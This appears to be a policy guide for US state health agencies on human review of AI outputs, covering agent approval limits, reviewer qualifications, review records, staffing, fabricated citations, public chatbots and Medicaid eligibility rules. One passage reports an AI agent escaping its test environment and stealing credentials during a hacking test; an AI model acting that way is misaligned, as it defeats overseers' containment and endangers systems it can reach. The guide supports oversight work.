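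Oklahoma's standard lets an official approve an "action authority envelope" for an AI agent, so that a person does not have to approve every action. The envelope sets out what the agent may do, which data it may use, and when it must hand over to a person. A person must still give approval before the agent affects eligibility for benefits, approves payments, changes official records or sends messages outside the state government.

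The standard is not entirely clear on whether that means approval each time. An agency might argue that approving the envelope once covers thousands of record changes. That argument would not work for granting benefits, because the standard separately prohibits AI agents from approving benefits on their own.

There are three main ways to keep a person in control of an agent, and they catch different errors.

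An employee can approve an agent's plan by reading the proposed steps before the agent starts. This takes little time and can reveal a wrong goal or a request for data the task does not need. But a step such as "update income from the pay stub" looks correct even if the agent later misreads the stub. Agents can also depart from the plan partway through, so the approval may not cover what they end up doing.

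**Approving each irreversible step.** The agent stops before any action that staff could not undo, such as deleting data or transferring funds. Oklahoma prohibits irreversible actions unless a person approves each one or the agency has tested a way to reverse or remedy them. Approval lets a person catch a harmful step before it happens, but only if the agency has correctly identified which steps are irreversible. For example, a change to an income record can look reversible even though an overnight program may use it to end someone's coverage.

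**Limiting what the agent may do.** An agent with read-only access cannot change a record, even if it misreads a pay stub. *Operationalizing Artificial Intelligence* (Marczewski, 2026) describes a Missouri framework that relies on narrow tasks, minimal access to tools and reversible actions. Such limits do not depend on a reviewer staying alert, but they do not prevent mistakes in the actions an agent is allowed to take. An agent with permission to update incomes can still enter the wrong one.

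Limits on an agent can also fail. FedScoop's *Federal AI needs an authority ladder before agents get the keys*, a September 2026 commentary, cites the July intrusion at the AI company Hugging Face, in which an agent escaped its test environment and stole credentials. This happened during a test of hacking ability, so it is weak evidence of how often a benefits agent would break its limits, but it is still a good reason to keep logs and a way to shut an agent down.

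A health agency should start with tight limits on what the AI can do, then require human approval for each step that staff cannot undo or that affects a person's benefits. Approving the AI's plan in advance also helps, but it is too weak a check to rely on alone.

For DCH, Oklahoma's level 2 is the safest fit with Policy 550. The agent can draft the whole renewal, and nothing outside the tool changes until an employee approves the draft. The employee reviews one file instead of 20 steps, provided the file shows the pay stub next to the income figure.

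Georgia may soon have to decide how far beyond that to go. Darwin AI's *Georgia Lays the Foundation for Responsible AI in State Government* (2026), a joint announcement with the Georgia Technology Authority, describes a plan to set up statewide AI oversight and then let agencies use Darwin's software to build "mission-specific agentic workflows."

The announcement quotes Georgia's chief information officer, Shawnzia Thomas, about oversight but not about agents. Nikhil Deshpande, the state's chief digital and AI officer, also discussed oversight and an inventory of AI uses in Government Technology's *Georgia Will Build Statewide AI ‘Guardrails’ With Darwin*. The article gives no date for the first agents and does not name the agencies that would use them. Georgia does not appear to have published the plan on a government website by early October 2026, so the joint announcement is the closest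 thing to official confirmation.

The Georgia Technology Authority bans generative AI from eligibility decisions. It also prohibits agencies from letting generative AI publish content to websites, emails or social media autonomously, so an agent built on generative AI could draft a renewal notice, but an employee would have to approve the notice before it went out.

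## Choosing the reviewer and carrying out the review

To catch and correct errors in AI outputs, a reviewer needs competence in the subject, access to the underlying evidence, enough time, and the authority to reject the output. The review can be useless if any of these is missing. For example, the public doesn't benefit when an experienced inspector spots a mistake but can't change the record.

### Who is qualified

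In PS-25-001, the Georgia Technology Authority assigns the review to the employee who would have been responsible for the content without the tool. This is the most practical test of competence, and a manager can usually apply it by asking who did the work before the agency bought the software.

The test identifies a reviewer by role rather than skill, though, so an employee in her second week qualifies if the work is hers. It also doesn't identify a reviewer for work that nobody did before, such as summarizing each of 40,000 public comments.

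The test can also fail for translations. If an agency used to send its notices to an outside translator, the employee responsible for the Spanish version may not read Spanish, and the translator is not a state employee. The Georgia Technology Authority wants people to review AI translations but does not require them to know the language. When the test doesn't identify a suitable reviewer, the agency should choose someone who could do the task without the AI.

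After a few years with a drafting tool, an agency may have nobody left who has written a notice from scratch, which could make experienced reviewers harder to find. Staff could stay in practice by doing some of the work without the tool.

Alabama OIT's *Alabama Generative AI Acceptable Use Policy* (2025) requires "appropriately knowledgeable and trained" reviewers to check generated content for accuracy, security and privacy. Few employees can check all three well, so an agency could have its security staff examine the tool before anyone uses it and have a program specialist check each output for accuracy. Federal rules already require appropriate expertise for denials in Medicaid managed care.

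Reviewers also need to know how AI tools fail. WaTech's *AI Policy* (2025), which applies to Washington State's agencies, requires basic training for all employees on how AI works and on the risk of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output when other evidence shows it is wrong. General training won't teach reviewers that a particular tool confuses gross income with net income, so the agency should also show them real mistakes from that tool.

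### Authority, evidence and time

Britain's data protection regulator, the ICO, asks in *Meaningful human involvement* whether a person can really influence a decision before it applies and has "the authority, discretion and competence to alter it." British law does not bind American state agencies, but they can use the same test. A supervisor could ask a reviewer to reject an output and watch what happens. If approving takes one click while rejecting takes a form and a manager's signature, reviewers will probably reject too few outputs.

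Performance measures can also put pressure on reviewers. An agency that ranks reviewers by cases cleared per day penalizes those who stop to correct errors, even if no manager objects to the corrections. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, advises that staff should be able to act independently without fear of repercussions, according to Fox Rothschild's *Effective Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making Systems* (2025).

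A reviewer also needs someone to call when the same error keeps appearing, because rejecting outputs one at a time does not fix the tool. The State of Oregon suggests that agencies decide in advance who can pause an AI system or roll it back.

Access to evidence means access to the original records, including any the tool did not use. The AI's explanation is no substitute, because it can sound convincing even when the tool has misread the file. Reviewers often lack this access for ordinary reasons. For example, a contractor's reviewer may have a login for the AI tool but not for the agency's case system.

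Under draft British guidance, a reviewer must consider the data and factors behind the decision and understand the system's limitations, according to Burges Salmon's *Automated decision making ICO consults on new guidance following DUAA reforms*. Both require time to read, and the law firm DLA Piper warns that an organization can nominally keep a person "in the loop" while giving them little time.

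### The review, step by step

Suppose a state agency that licenses nursing homes uses an AI tool to sort complaints. A woman writes that her mother has bruises nobody at the nursing home can explain. The tool summarizes her letter and recommends routine priority, which would put the inspection several weeks away.

1. **Identify the intended action.** The reviewer works out what will happen if she accepts the output. Here, an inspector would arrive in weeks instead of days. If the agency only wanted the summary for a monthly count of complaints, a quicker look would do.

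2. **Open the source record.** She reads the letter and its attachments before she relies on the summary. The State of Oregon recommends systems that provide clear citations and traceable sources, which make this step faster. But a citation leads only to what the tool used, so she also has to look at the rest of the file.

3. **Check the facts that would cause harm if wrong.** Oregon's list for low-risk outputs includes names, dates, amounts and thresholds, as well as policy citations and conclusions. In this case, the resident's name, the facility and the date of the injury matter most. Under the Georgia Technology Authority's *Guidelines for state entities when using Generative AI* (2025), employees should find a reliable source for every fact an AI provides. That is realistic for a one-page summary. In a 60-page report, the reviewer should start with the facts that could do harm in case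 she runs out of time.

4. **Check the rule applied.** An output can have all the facts right and still apply the wrong rule. The reviewer opens the agency's current priority rules and finds that an unexplained injury calls for an urgent visit. She doesn't rely on the tool's quotation of the rule, which could come from an old version.

5. **Look for what is missing.** Rereading the summary won't reveal an omission. She compares the file with a short list of things every summary should cover, such as injuries, earlier complaints and other residents at risk. An attachment mentions a second resident with bruises, and the tool left it out. The New Mexico Health Care Authority requires staff to verify completeness and relevance as well as accuracy.

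6. **Decide.** She can accept the output, correct it, reject it or pass it to someone with more expertise. Here she corrects the summary and changes the priority to urgent. If she were unsure, she should pass the case on instead of accepting the recommendation, so the agency needs to name someone who takes such cases.

7. **Record the reasons.** A sentence or two is usually enough, such as "Unexplained injury requires an urgent visit. Tool missed the attachment about a second resident."

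### Judging before seeing the AI's answer

In a stricter version of this procedure, the software hides the AI's recommendation until the reviewer has recorded her own. She would read the complaint and mark it "urgent" before seeing the tool's recommendation of "routine." The disagreement gives her a reason to look at the file again, and sometimes the tool's recommendation will be right.

The argument for having reviewers judge a case before they see the tool's answer is that the answer influences them. The EDPS warns that system outputs can nudge people toward certain decisions or reinforce their existing biases, according to Fox Rothschild's *12 Myths About Automated Decision-Making Systems Per the EDPS* (2025). The Georgia Technology Authority describes a related problem, confirmation bias, in which people quickly accept an output that matches their expectations. Judging first does less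 to prevent confirmation bias, because a reviewer whose own answer is wrong will feel more certain of it if the tool makes the same mistake.

The main drawback of having reviewers judge each case before seeing the tool's answer is the extra time. Suppose an employee needs nine minutes to decide a case from scratch and six minutes to check the tool's answer properly. For 100 cases, judging first takes at least 15 hours instead of 10. Since the employee could decide the cases without the tool in 15 hours, the tool provides a second opinion but saves no labor.

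Having the reviewer decide before she sees the AI's answer can be worthwhile when a mistake would do serious, lasting harm and the answer is one of a few options, such as a priority level. It does not suit drafting, because the reviewer would have to write her own letter first. An agency could also hide the AI's answer in a random 10 of every 100 cases. This would add about 30 minutes and show how often reviewers disagree with the tool when they haven't seen its answer.

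Neither Georgia's Policy 550 nor Oregon's guidance requires reviewers to make their own judgment before seeing the AI output, so an agency that wants this has to put it in its own procedures.

### Oregon's guidance

Oregon's guidance on human review, issued on 16 June 2026, requires a responsible person to confirm that an output is factually correct, appropriate for use and something she is willing to stand behind. Checking that the output is appropriate catches problems that fact-checking would miss, because an accurate summary can still disclose a patient's diagnosis to colleagues who have no need to know it.

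In Oregon, review also includes approving the output's release. Before an agency submits each proposed use of AI to the state's technology office, the State of Oregon's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Usage Procedure* (2026) requires it to set out what reviewers must check, who may review and who is responsible for final approval.

The April draft in Oregon's *Responsible Usage of Artificial Intelligence* did not require agencies to name a final approver. Adding that requirement was an improvement, because when several people handle a document, each can assume that someone else checked it.

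Oregon also has a test of personal responsibility. Before releasing an output, the reviewer should honestly be able to accept that "If this is wrong, it's on me." The test takes seconds and may stop someone from forwarding text she hasn't read. But it measures her confidence, so a reviewer who trusts the tool too much will easily pass. It is also unfair to an employee without access to the file, who would be taking responsibility for something she could not check.

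For many uses, an ordinary sign-off is enough. Under the State of Oregon's *Copilot General Usage Policy* (2026), which covers Microsoft's AI assistant, pressing "send" on an email indicates that the sender has reviewed the AI's text and stands behind it. Employees must treat the text as a "rough draft" and fit their review to its content and audience. They may ask a manager how much review it needs.

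This works well for a message between colleagues, because the recipient knows whom to ask about a mistake.

Oregon leaves it to judgment when a use also needs a review log, which records who reviewed what, and when someone should audit that log. A health agency could require a log in two situations:

- The output affects a person's benefits, care or payment.
- The reviewer is not the person whose name appears on the final document.

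Audits are most useful where staff approve many similar outputs. If a log shows that one employee approved 400 outputs in an hour, that is a warning sign even if each approval looks normal on its own.

Scaling the records to the risk is consistent with European advice. EDPS (2026) recommends more formal and robust oversight where automated processing is likely to put people's rights at high risk, and accepts lighter arrangements elsewhere.

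Oregon is still developing its requirements for AI systems that handle confidential "level 3" data, but they already include logs of access and of requests to the system. Vendors may not retain the data they process, so the agency should plan to keep the logs itself. It should also keep a separate review log, because the other logs could show that an employee opened an output but not what she checked.

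### Labels and records in Georgia

In Georgia, agencies must label generative AI content and keep records of its review, in addition to signing off on it. Three documents from the Georgia Technology Authority cover this, and their requirements differ. The authority's website also lists PS-25-001 as SS-25-001.

| Document | What the label must include | What to keep |
|---|---|---|
| PS-25-001, standard for generative AI | The tool, a summary of the prompt or task, and the reviewer's or editor's identity | Prompts, responses and reviews |
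| GS-25-001, guidelines for generative AI | The model; for official documents, also the prompt, the company and the date | Queries and responses, saved outside the tool |
| SS-23-002, standard for all AI | No label specified | The purpose, inputs, outputs and any actions taken |

An employee who follows only the guidelines would leave the reviewer's name off the label and break the standard. The guidelines also don't require a citation when AI only helps with brainstorming, but the standard requires a label on any content that AI "assisted." The safest course is to follow the standard and add the company and date to official documents.

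The guidelines also advise employees to clear their chats regularly, which reduces the data the tool holds. Employees need to save the prompts and responses first. Software that automatically copies these into the case file would be more reliable than expecting employees to remember.

PS-25-001 does not set its own retention period, but Georgia's general records retention schedules may apply. The state's open records laws may also apply, so a reviewer should write her reasons assuming that the person concerned may read them.

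The State of Georgia's *Guidance for the Use of AI Tools* is looser than the standard. It allows any "responsible individual" to review an output and recommends audit logs "where applicable." Agencies should still keep the records that the standard requires.

The State of Oregon's *User disclosure mechanism* (2026) takes a different approach to labels. Its suggested wording for low-risk uses includes "Reviewed by staff", and agencies are not to name the model. Most readers would learn little from a model's name, but an auditor tracing a series of errors needs to know which version of which tool produced them. The agency should therefore keep that information in its own records.

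### A model review record

The example record below is for the nursing home complaint. It includes the main items that Georgia's two standards require, plus what the reviewer opened, checked and found missing.

| Field | Example entry |
|---|---|
| Case and intended action | Nursing home complaint; set the inspection priority |
| Tool, version and date | Complaint sorter, version 2.1, 5 October 2026 |
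| Prompt and output | Saved in the case file |
| Sources opened | Letter and one attachment |
| Facts checked | Resident, facility, date of injury |
| Rule applied | Agency priority rules, current version |
| Missing from the output | A second resident with bruises |
| Decision and action taken | Corrected the summary; changed routine to urgent |
| Reason | The rules require an urgent visit for an unexplained injury |
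| Reviewer and time | J. Smith, complaint specialist, 10:04 to 10:11 |

Software can fill in the tool, the version, the saved prompt and the times. The reviewer should enter the rest herself, because pre-filled entries could record checks that nobody made.

The form for recording a review should be short, because one that takes two minutes to complete uses a third of a six-minute review. Asking for reasons only when a reviewer rejects an output saves time but makes approval the easier choice. However, busy reviewers who have to give a reason every time may paste in the same sentence. A reasonable compromise is to require reasons for every decision about a person's benefits, care or payment, and otherwise only for corrections and rejections.

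### How many reviewers the work needs

Suppose an agency has five reviewers who each spend seven hours a day on review. If the AI tool produces 2,000 outputs a day, they have 63 seconds for each one. That is long enough to read about 250 words, but not to open a case file, check the facts and the rule, and record a decision.

If a proper review takes six minutes, reviewing 2,000 outputs a day takes 200 hours. At seven hours of review per person per day, the agency needs about 29 reviewers, 24 more than it has. If a tenth of the staff are absent on a typical day, it needs 32.

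The existing five can properly review 350 outputs a day, which leaves 1,650. The agency has to choose what to do about them:

| Choice | What it means in numbers | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Hire enough reviewers | 24 more people | Cost |
| Speed up the review by showing the source next to the output | 10 more people if a review drops to three minutes | Works only if reviewers were losing time searching for records |
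| Stop producing outputs that nobody uses | 7 more people if 1,200 of the 2,000 are unnecessary | Staff may disagree about which ones they need |
| Review some outputs fully and others briefly | 200 reviews of six minutes and 1,800 of 30 seconds, with no new staff | A serious case may get the brief review |
| Review only a sample | 350 outputs reviewed and 1,650 not | Breaks Policy 550 if staff act on the rest |
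| Let outputs wait | A backlog of 33,000 after 20 working days | People wait longer for decisions |

Cutting unnecessary outputs is the best place to start, because it saves time without weakening any review.

Mixing full and brief reviews can also work if 30 seconds is enough for the simpler outputs, as when an employee compares one number with a scanned form. The agency should not let the AI tool select which cases get the brief review, because a serious complaint that the tool misclassified as routine would then get the least human attention.

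The five reviewers would take about 94 working days to clear a backlog of 33,000 outputs, even if no new ones arrived.

An agency should do this arithmetic before it buys the tool, because review time can change the business case. If each case takes nine minutes without AI, 2,000 cases a day require 43 employees. With proper review, the agency still needs 29, so the tool saves 14 positions. If the agency budgets for five reviewers, it would expect to save 38 positions, but those reviewers could handle the caseload only by spending about a minute on each output.

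## Reviewing documents, notices and public information

A page of AI-drafted text can contain dozens of claims, and a wrong date reads as smoothly as a correct one. A reviewer therefore needs to know which errors are common in that kind of document and what to check the document against.

### Georgia's limits on drafting

In PS-25-001, its standard for generative AI, the Georgia Technology Authority sorts common uses into acceptable, conditional and prohibited. These are the entries that matter most for a health agency's documents:

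| Use | Acceptable | Conditional | Prohibited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal summaries | Summarizing meeting notes or memos, with attribution | Using a summary after staff review it | Sharing an unreviewed summary as an official record or public communication |
| Public communications | First drafts that staff review and edit | Public chatbots, after a bias and safety review | Letting the tool publish on its own |
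| Policy drafting | Brainstorming wording, summarizing research | Sharing text after a review for tone, bias and policy implications | Making legal, disciplinary or eligibility decisions |
| Translation | Draft translations and captions | Human review, especially of formal or legal documents | Relying on the tool alone to translate legal documents |
| Legal analysis | Organizing and summarizing non-sensitive legal text | Use only with oversight by legal staff | Giving legal advice or determining compliance status |

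Even "acceptable" uses need review before official use. The web version of the standard leaves this table out, so employees should consult the PDF.

An employee can accidentally break the ban on AI eligibility decisions while using the tool to draft a letter. If she decides that an applicant's income is too high and asks the tool to write the letter, it is only drafting. But if she gives it his file and asks for "a suitable letter," the tool determines the outcome and the reason, and she is reviewing its decision. She should enter the outcome and the reason before the tool writes anything.

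The ban on determining compliance status affects facility inspections in the same way. An inspector could have the tool tidy her notes, but she has to decide herself whether a nursing home broke a rule.

The standard is inconsistent about personal data. Its table prohibits using generative AI to process personally identifiable information, while the main text allows it with formal approval. The approval process would serve little purpose if the ban were absolute, so the main text probably prevails. An agency should still get written confirmation of this before it drafts notices from case files.

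### What to check in each document

Georgia's standard does not assign a reviewer to each type of document. The last column suggests who would know enough to catch the errors.

| Document | Typical errors | Check against | Who should sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal summary | A proposal becomes a decision; an objection disappears | Notes or recording | The employee who would have written it |
| Public health advice | Outdated advice; adult advice applied to children; invented studies | Current guidance and the studies themselves | A clinician or epidemiologist in the program |
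| Translated letter | A missing "not"; the wrong name for a program; an ambiguous date | The approved English version | A qualified translator who knows the program's terms |
| Benefit notice | The wrong reason, rule, amount or deadline | Case file, current rules and approved template | An eligibility specialist for the letter, a lawyer for the template |
| Contract | A missing clause; amounts that differ from the deal | Agreed terms and the standard contract | The contract manager and a lawyer |
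| Agency rule | "May" instead of "must"; a definition that conflicts with the statute | The statute, existing rules and cited evidence | The program's head and the general counsel |
| Hearing decision | Testimony nobody gave; invented precedents | The hearing record and the law | The hearing officer who heard the case |

Contracts and rules need a word-by-word comparison with the previous version. An employee who asks an AI tool to shorten a contract may get back a clean draft that omits the clause letting the agency audit the vendor. Comparison software will show that deletion, but it won't show that a clause is missing from both versions.

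A reviewer who reads only English can't approve a Spanish letter. Translating it back into English with a second tool may expose a missing "not," but it can also hide awkward or misleading wording. Many Spanish speakers read 10/11 as 10 November, so the letter should spell out the month. When reviewing translations, agencies should treat benefit notices as legal documents because they explain appeal rights. Federal language-access rules may add requirements for machine translation.

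Hearing decisions need the strictest limits on AI use. A hearing officer who starts from an AI draft may adopt its assessment of which witness was believable, and that assessment often decides the case. She should write the findings and the outcome herself. An AI tool could then help with formatting or flag citations for her to check.

### Fabricated citations

AI tools can invent studies with plausible titles and attribute them to real researchers. No example from a US state health agency's documents appears to be public, but the federal Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) has published two documents that cite studies that apparently do not exist.

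The first was the "Make America Healthy Again" report on children's health, from May 2025. Becker's Hospital Review's *Experts scrutinize ‘MAHA’ report’s AI use* describes a Washington Post review of the report's 522 citations, some of which named the wrong authors or studies that do not exist. At least 21 links were dead, although a dead link alone doesn't show that a study is fake.

The claim that AI produced the false citations is an inference. Some links contained "oaicite", a marker associated with OpenAI's tools. This is good evidence that someone used such a tool to find some of the references, but it doesn't show who wrote the text or where each false citation came from. In a New York Times article reproduced by the AI Incident Database, one expert on scientific errors did not know whether the government had used AI. An HHS spokeswoman did not explain the fabricated references and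 called the problems "minor citation and formatting errors."

The updated version of RFK Jr.'s MAHA report replaced the fake citations and in places changed how it presented the findings (Tuquero, 2025). A reviewer who had checked each cited source before publication could have made those changes then.

In the second case, which went to court, HHS had cited seven articles in documents setting new conditions for teen pregnancy prevention grants. HealthDay's *Community Health Grants Spared For Now* (2026) reports that two of the articles appeared to be invented and three others were not in the journals credited. Judge Christopher Cooper called such references "a hallmark of AI-generated citations." *Nova sramota Kennedyjeva ministarstva*, a Croatian news article from 24sata, notes that he did not find that HHS had used AI.

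Cooper temporarily blocked the new conditions in August 2026, partly because of the citations. In a passage quoted in The New Republic's *Judge Tells RFK Jr. to Stop Using Fake AI Studies*, he also faulted HHS for giving no explanation or evidence for requiring abstinence-only strategies across the board. The case was still open in mid-September, according to Georgetown Law's list of filings.

The seven articles show why a reviewer has to do more than search for a title. A search would have exposed the two that appeared to be invented. But three others were real papers credited to the wrong journals, according to 24sata, so a reviewer would have found them and still needed to compare the details. She would also have to read each article to check whether it supports the claim.

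Searching is quick by comparison. At two minutes per title, one employee could search for all 522 references in the "Make America Healthy Again" report in about 17 hours.

Experts can miss fake citations when they don't search for them. In CBS News' *AI is fabricating citations in biomedical studies, researchers find*, Columbia nursing professor Maxim Topaz said an AI app had put a fake citation in one of his papers. The citation passed several layers of peer review before an editor noticed it.

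Topaz then led an audit of 2.47 million biomedical papers. His team counted a reference as fabricated if its title was missing from four large databases, and found 4,046 fabricated references, according to The Decoder's *AI-hallucinated citations are creeping into papers that shape clinical guidelines, researchers warn*. The rate was 57% higher in review articles than in other papers. An agency that bases health advice on a review article should therefore open the main studies it cites, even if the review article is real.

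Contractors can also introduce fake citations. *Deloitte allegedly cited AI-generated research in a million-dollar report* (Paoli, 2025) describes fake studies in a report on nurse and doctor shortages that the consulting firm wrote for a Canadian province. A state agency could require contractors to supply a copy of or link to every cited source, then check the important ones itself. Requiring contractors to disclose their use of AI also helps, but a disclosure doesn't show that anyone checked the citations.

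### A notice with the wrong rule and deadline

Suppose an eligibility specialist decides to end a man's Medicaid because his income has risen. An AI tool drafts a notice that is dated 5 October, cites section 4 of the state's rules and gives him 60 days to request a hearing.

In this invented state, section 4 covers appeals to managed care plans. The right rule is section 9, which gives him 30 days to request a hearing, until 4 November. If he trusts the notice and requests one on 20 November, he will be 16 days late.

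| Check | Does it expose the wrong rule? | Does it expose the wrong deadline? |
|---|---|---|
| Read the draft for sense | No | No |
| Confirm that section 4 exists | No, because it does | No |
| Compare the draft with the case file | No, though it could expose a wrong income | No |
| Open section 4 and read it | Yes, it covers a different kind of appeal | It raises doubt but doesn't give the right deadline |
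| Look up the rule for ending coverage, without using the draft's citation | Yes | Yes |
| Compare the draft with the approved template | Yes, if the template is current | Yes, if the template is current |
| Compare a Spanish translation with the English draft | No | No, because both give 60 days |

Looking up the rule independently is the most reliable check because it doesn't depend on anything the tool wrote. Comparing the draft with a template is faster, but someone has to keep the template up to date. The agency should also approve the English version before sending it for translation.

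Better still, the agency could stop the tool from writing the deadline. A lawyer would approve a fixed paragraph for each kind of decision, and ordinary software would insert it. The specialist would then only have to check that the notice contains the right paragraph and that the rest matches the case.

If the notice has already gone out, the agency should find every notice that cites section 4 and send corrected versions. Georgia agencies must also report significant generative AI incidents to the Georgia Technology Authority within 48 hours. The standard doesn't define "significant," but a wrong appeal deadline in a batch of notices should count.

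### Chatbots that answer the public

Chatbot answers reach the public without anyone reading them first. Oklahoma's Medicaid agency has used a chatbot called SoonerGuide on its website since April 2026 and later added it to its phone lines. It had answered about 308,834 questions and taken about 95,123 calls, according to Government Technology's *Oklahoma Launches AI Chatbot to Answer Medicaid Questions*.

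Those figures measure how much people use it, and the agency does not appear to have published how often the answers are right. Spending one minute reading each answer would take about 5,100 hours, or nearly three years of one employee's working time, so the agency has to rely on other forms of review.

Testing a chatbot before launch can catch errors that would otherwise reach thousands of people. Indiana had agency IT directors, communications staff, lawyers and focus groups of residents test its statewide chatbot, Ask Indiana, according to StateTech (2026). A health agency could take 200 questions from its call center, have specialists write the correct answers, and compare the chatbot's answers with theirs. The agency should repeat the test whenever the rules or the underlying model change.

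The test also needs questions the chatbot should refuse. Georgia prohibits generative AI chatbots from answering legal, medical or emergency questions, but users may combine these with questions about coverage. Someone may ask, "My chest hurts, does Medicaid pay for an ambulance?" A chatbot that treats this as only a coverage question could delay emergency care.

Approved answers give the agency more control because staff can check the wording in advance, which comes closest to meeting Policy 550. SoonerGuide gives specific responses on some topics, such as children's eligibility, that staff can approve this way. The chatbot can still give an approved answer that doesn't fit the question, for example by quoting the children's income limit to a parent asking about her own coverage. The agency should test whether the chatbot matches questions to the right answers and name someone to update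 the answers when income limits change.

Some callers will need to speak to an employee. SoonerGuide's greeting tells callers that it gives only general information and cannot review cases, determine eligibility or offer legal advice. But the Oklahoma Health Care Authority (2026) lists "I need help with a letter I received in the mail" among the questions SoonerGuide can help with. A caller whose letter ends her coverage may need to know how to appeal. The safest response is to use an approved sentence telling her to check the letter for a deadline, then transfer her to an employee.

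Transfers need testing too. Insure Oklahoma's *Agent/Employer News* (2026) tells callers to ask specifically for an Insure Oklahoma agent if SoonerGuide can't answer their question, so that the call goes to the right place. A caller who doesn't know which program she is in could easily end up in the wrong queue.

After launch, staff should read a sample of transcripts. As with scanned forms, even if a random sample of 300 contained no errors, there could still be roughly 3,000 wrong answers among the 308,834. The agency should sample each language separately, because if 1% of the conversations are in Vietnamese, a sample of 300 will include only about three of them. It should also read extra transcripts about deadlines and lost coverage, where a wrong answer does the most harm.

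An agency can avoid much of this difficulty by giving the chatbot to its employees instead, as in Georgia's call center project. Digital Government Hub's *Helping the Helpers* describes a randomized trial and a 14-week pilot in Los Angeles of a chatbot for caseworkers who help people with Medicaid and food assistance. The chatbot improved the caseworkers' accuracy by an average of 40%, with the largest gains in the hardest cases. This result is encouraging for chatbots used by caseworkers, but it doesn't show how accurate the chatbot would be if the public used it directly.

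## Reviewing decisions on eligibility and benefit levels

A reviewer has to check the decision behind a notice, because a notice can cite the right rule and deadline and still end the coverage of someone who qualifies. State Medicaid agencies decide who is eligible and, in some programs, how much help each person gets, such as weekly hours of home care. Denials of particular treatments also raise clinical questions.

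### Where automation enters

A Medicaid applicant reports her income, household, address, and citizenship or immigration status. The agency compares her answers with wage records and other data. Its software then applies the rules for each eligibility category she might fit, because pregnant women, parents, people with disabilities and other low-income adults qualify on different terms. The result is an approval, a denial or a request for more information.

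Software can read an applicant's documents, match her to outside records, apply the rules and write the notice. A mistake in an early step carries through to the later ones. If the matching software confuses the applicant with another woman of the same name, the agency may apply the correct income limit to the wrong woman's wages. A reviewer who only repeats the calculation will get the same wrong answer, so the reviewer also has to check that the wages are the applicant's.

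Renewals rely even more on existing data. Under 42 CFR 435.916, a state must first try an ex parte renewal, which means renewing a person's coverage from reliable information it already has, without asking her for anything. If that information is not enough, the state generally sends her a partly completed form and gives her at least 30 days to return it.

Federal rules favor automation when the data support coverage. Data that don't support coverage are weaker evidence. A missing wage record may mean that a person has no job, but it may also mean that she is self-employed, her employer reported late or the software searched for the wrong name.

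Georgia's Policy 550 doesn't distinguish between automatic renewals and proposed terminations. If the Department of Community Health (DCH) used an AI tool to match records, an employee would have to review every case of either kind. DCH could avoid much of that work by using ordinary if-then rules for simple renewals, but it would first have to settle whether the policy covers such rules.

### Who may determine eligibility

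Federal Medicaid law requires each state to put a single agency in charge of its program. Under 42 CFR 431.10, that agency may determine eligibility itself or delegate the authority to certain other government bodies, mainly the state's cash assistance agency, the federal agency that runs Supplemental Security Income, and a government-run health insurance exchange. Any body that receives this authority must hire and manage staff on merit.

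A private contractor's employees can answer calls, scan documents and request missing pay stubs, but a public employee should decide whether a vague letter from an employer proves what the applicant claims. A contract that makes the contractor's employees the only human reviewers of proposed denials would be risky, even if they were well trained.

The regulation does not mention software. A program that applies income limits written by the agency is arguably just carrying out the agency's decision. That argument is much weaker for a vendor's model that scores how believable an applicant's explanation is, because the agency did not write the standard and may be unable to explain it.

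The agency also may not delegate its power to make policy. A software update that changes how the system counts overtime pay can have the same effect as a new policy. Agency officials should therefore approve any change to the eligibility logic before the vendor installs it, and test it on old cases whose correct answers they know.

### Notice, reasons and a hearing

Before ending or reducing someone's Medicaid, a state must usually send written notice at least 10 days in advance. Under 42 CFR 431, subpart E, the notice must include the specific reasons for the action, the regulations that support it, and instructions for requesting a hearing. If the person requests a hearing before the action takes effect, coverage generally continues until the hearing decision. The hearing officer must not have been directly involved in the original decision.

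These rules give a reviewer of AI outputs a practical test. If she cannot write the specific reason for the decision in a sentence, she is not ready to approve the notice. For example, "Our records show 52 hours of work in March, and we have no record of your second job" tells the recipient what to correct, unlike "The system could not verify your eligibility."

The person also has the right to examine her case file and the documents the agency will use at the hearing. An agency that buys a scoring tool should make sure its contract lets it disclose how the tool produced a result.

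### The community engagement requirement

A 2025 federal law requires certain adults on Medicaid to show, from 1 January 2027, that they work, study or volunteer. Eligibility decisions will then depend on information that most states have never had to check. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the federal agency that oversees Medicaid, set out the details in an interim final rule that took effect on 31 July 2026.

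According to CMS's *Medicaid Program; Community Engagement Requirement for Certain Individuals* (2026), a person can meet the requirement for a month in any of these ways:

- 80 hours of work, community service or a work program, or a combination of them
- at least half-time enrollment in an educational program
- monthly income of at least 80 times the federal minimum wage, which comes to $580

Many people are exempt, including pregnant women, parents of children aged 13 or under, people caring for a disabled person, medically frail people, and veterans with a total disability rating.

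The new federal work requirement applies in the 40 states, plus the District of Columbia, that expanded Medicaid to low-income adults. It also applies in states that cover similar adults through a federal demonstration program, such as Georgia, which has had its own work requirement under Pathways to Coverage since July 2023. Nebraska announced in December 2025 that it would apply the federal requirement from 1 May 2026, eight months before the deadline.

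CMS puts the number of adults in the expansion group at roughly 20 million, and most of them will need a renewal every six months instead of every year. State agencies could have to process close to 40 million renewals a year.

#### What the data checks can settle

A state must try to verify compliance from information it has, or should have, before it asks the person for anything. The sources include payroll data, food assistance records, the person's case file and the past 12 months of medical claims. Either a computer or an employee can retrieve the information.

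If the first source doesn't show that a person complied, the state must keep looking. For example, if a man qualified last time by working 80 hours and the wage data no longer show those hours, the state must still check for schooling, volunteering, sufficient income and every exemption. Once it finds proof of compliance, it can generally stop.

A state can use a data match to decide a case in a person's favor, but it needs more than a failed match to decide against her. CMS prohibits states from ending coverage based on such data until the person has had a chance to dispute the data and provide her own information.

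The rule's provisions on verification and noncompliance do not mention AI or require an employee to look at a failed match before the first notice goes out. A state that wants human review at that point has to require it in its own procedures.

#### The steps before coverage ends

When the data do not prove that an enrolled person complied, the state has to take these steps:

1. **Send a notice of noncompliance.** It must explain which months the state is checking, how to prove compliance or an exemption, and the deadline. Despite its name, the notice is a request for information and not a finding that the person broke the rule.
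2. **Wait 30 days.** The period starts when the person receives the notice, which the state presumes is five days after the date on it. Her coverage continues.
3. **Consider every other basis for Medicaid.** A woman who has not shown 80 hours might qualify because of a disability.
4. **Send a notice of termination.** It must go out at least 10 days before coverage ends, with specific reasons and the right to a hearing.
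5. **End coverage.** The state must do so by the end of the month after the one in which the 30 days ran out.

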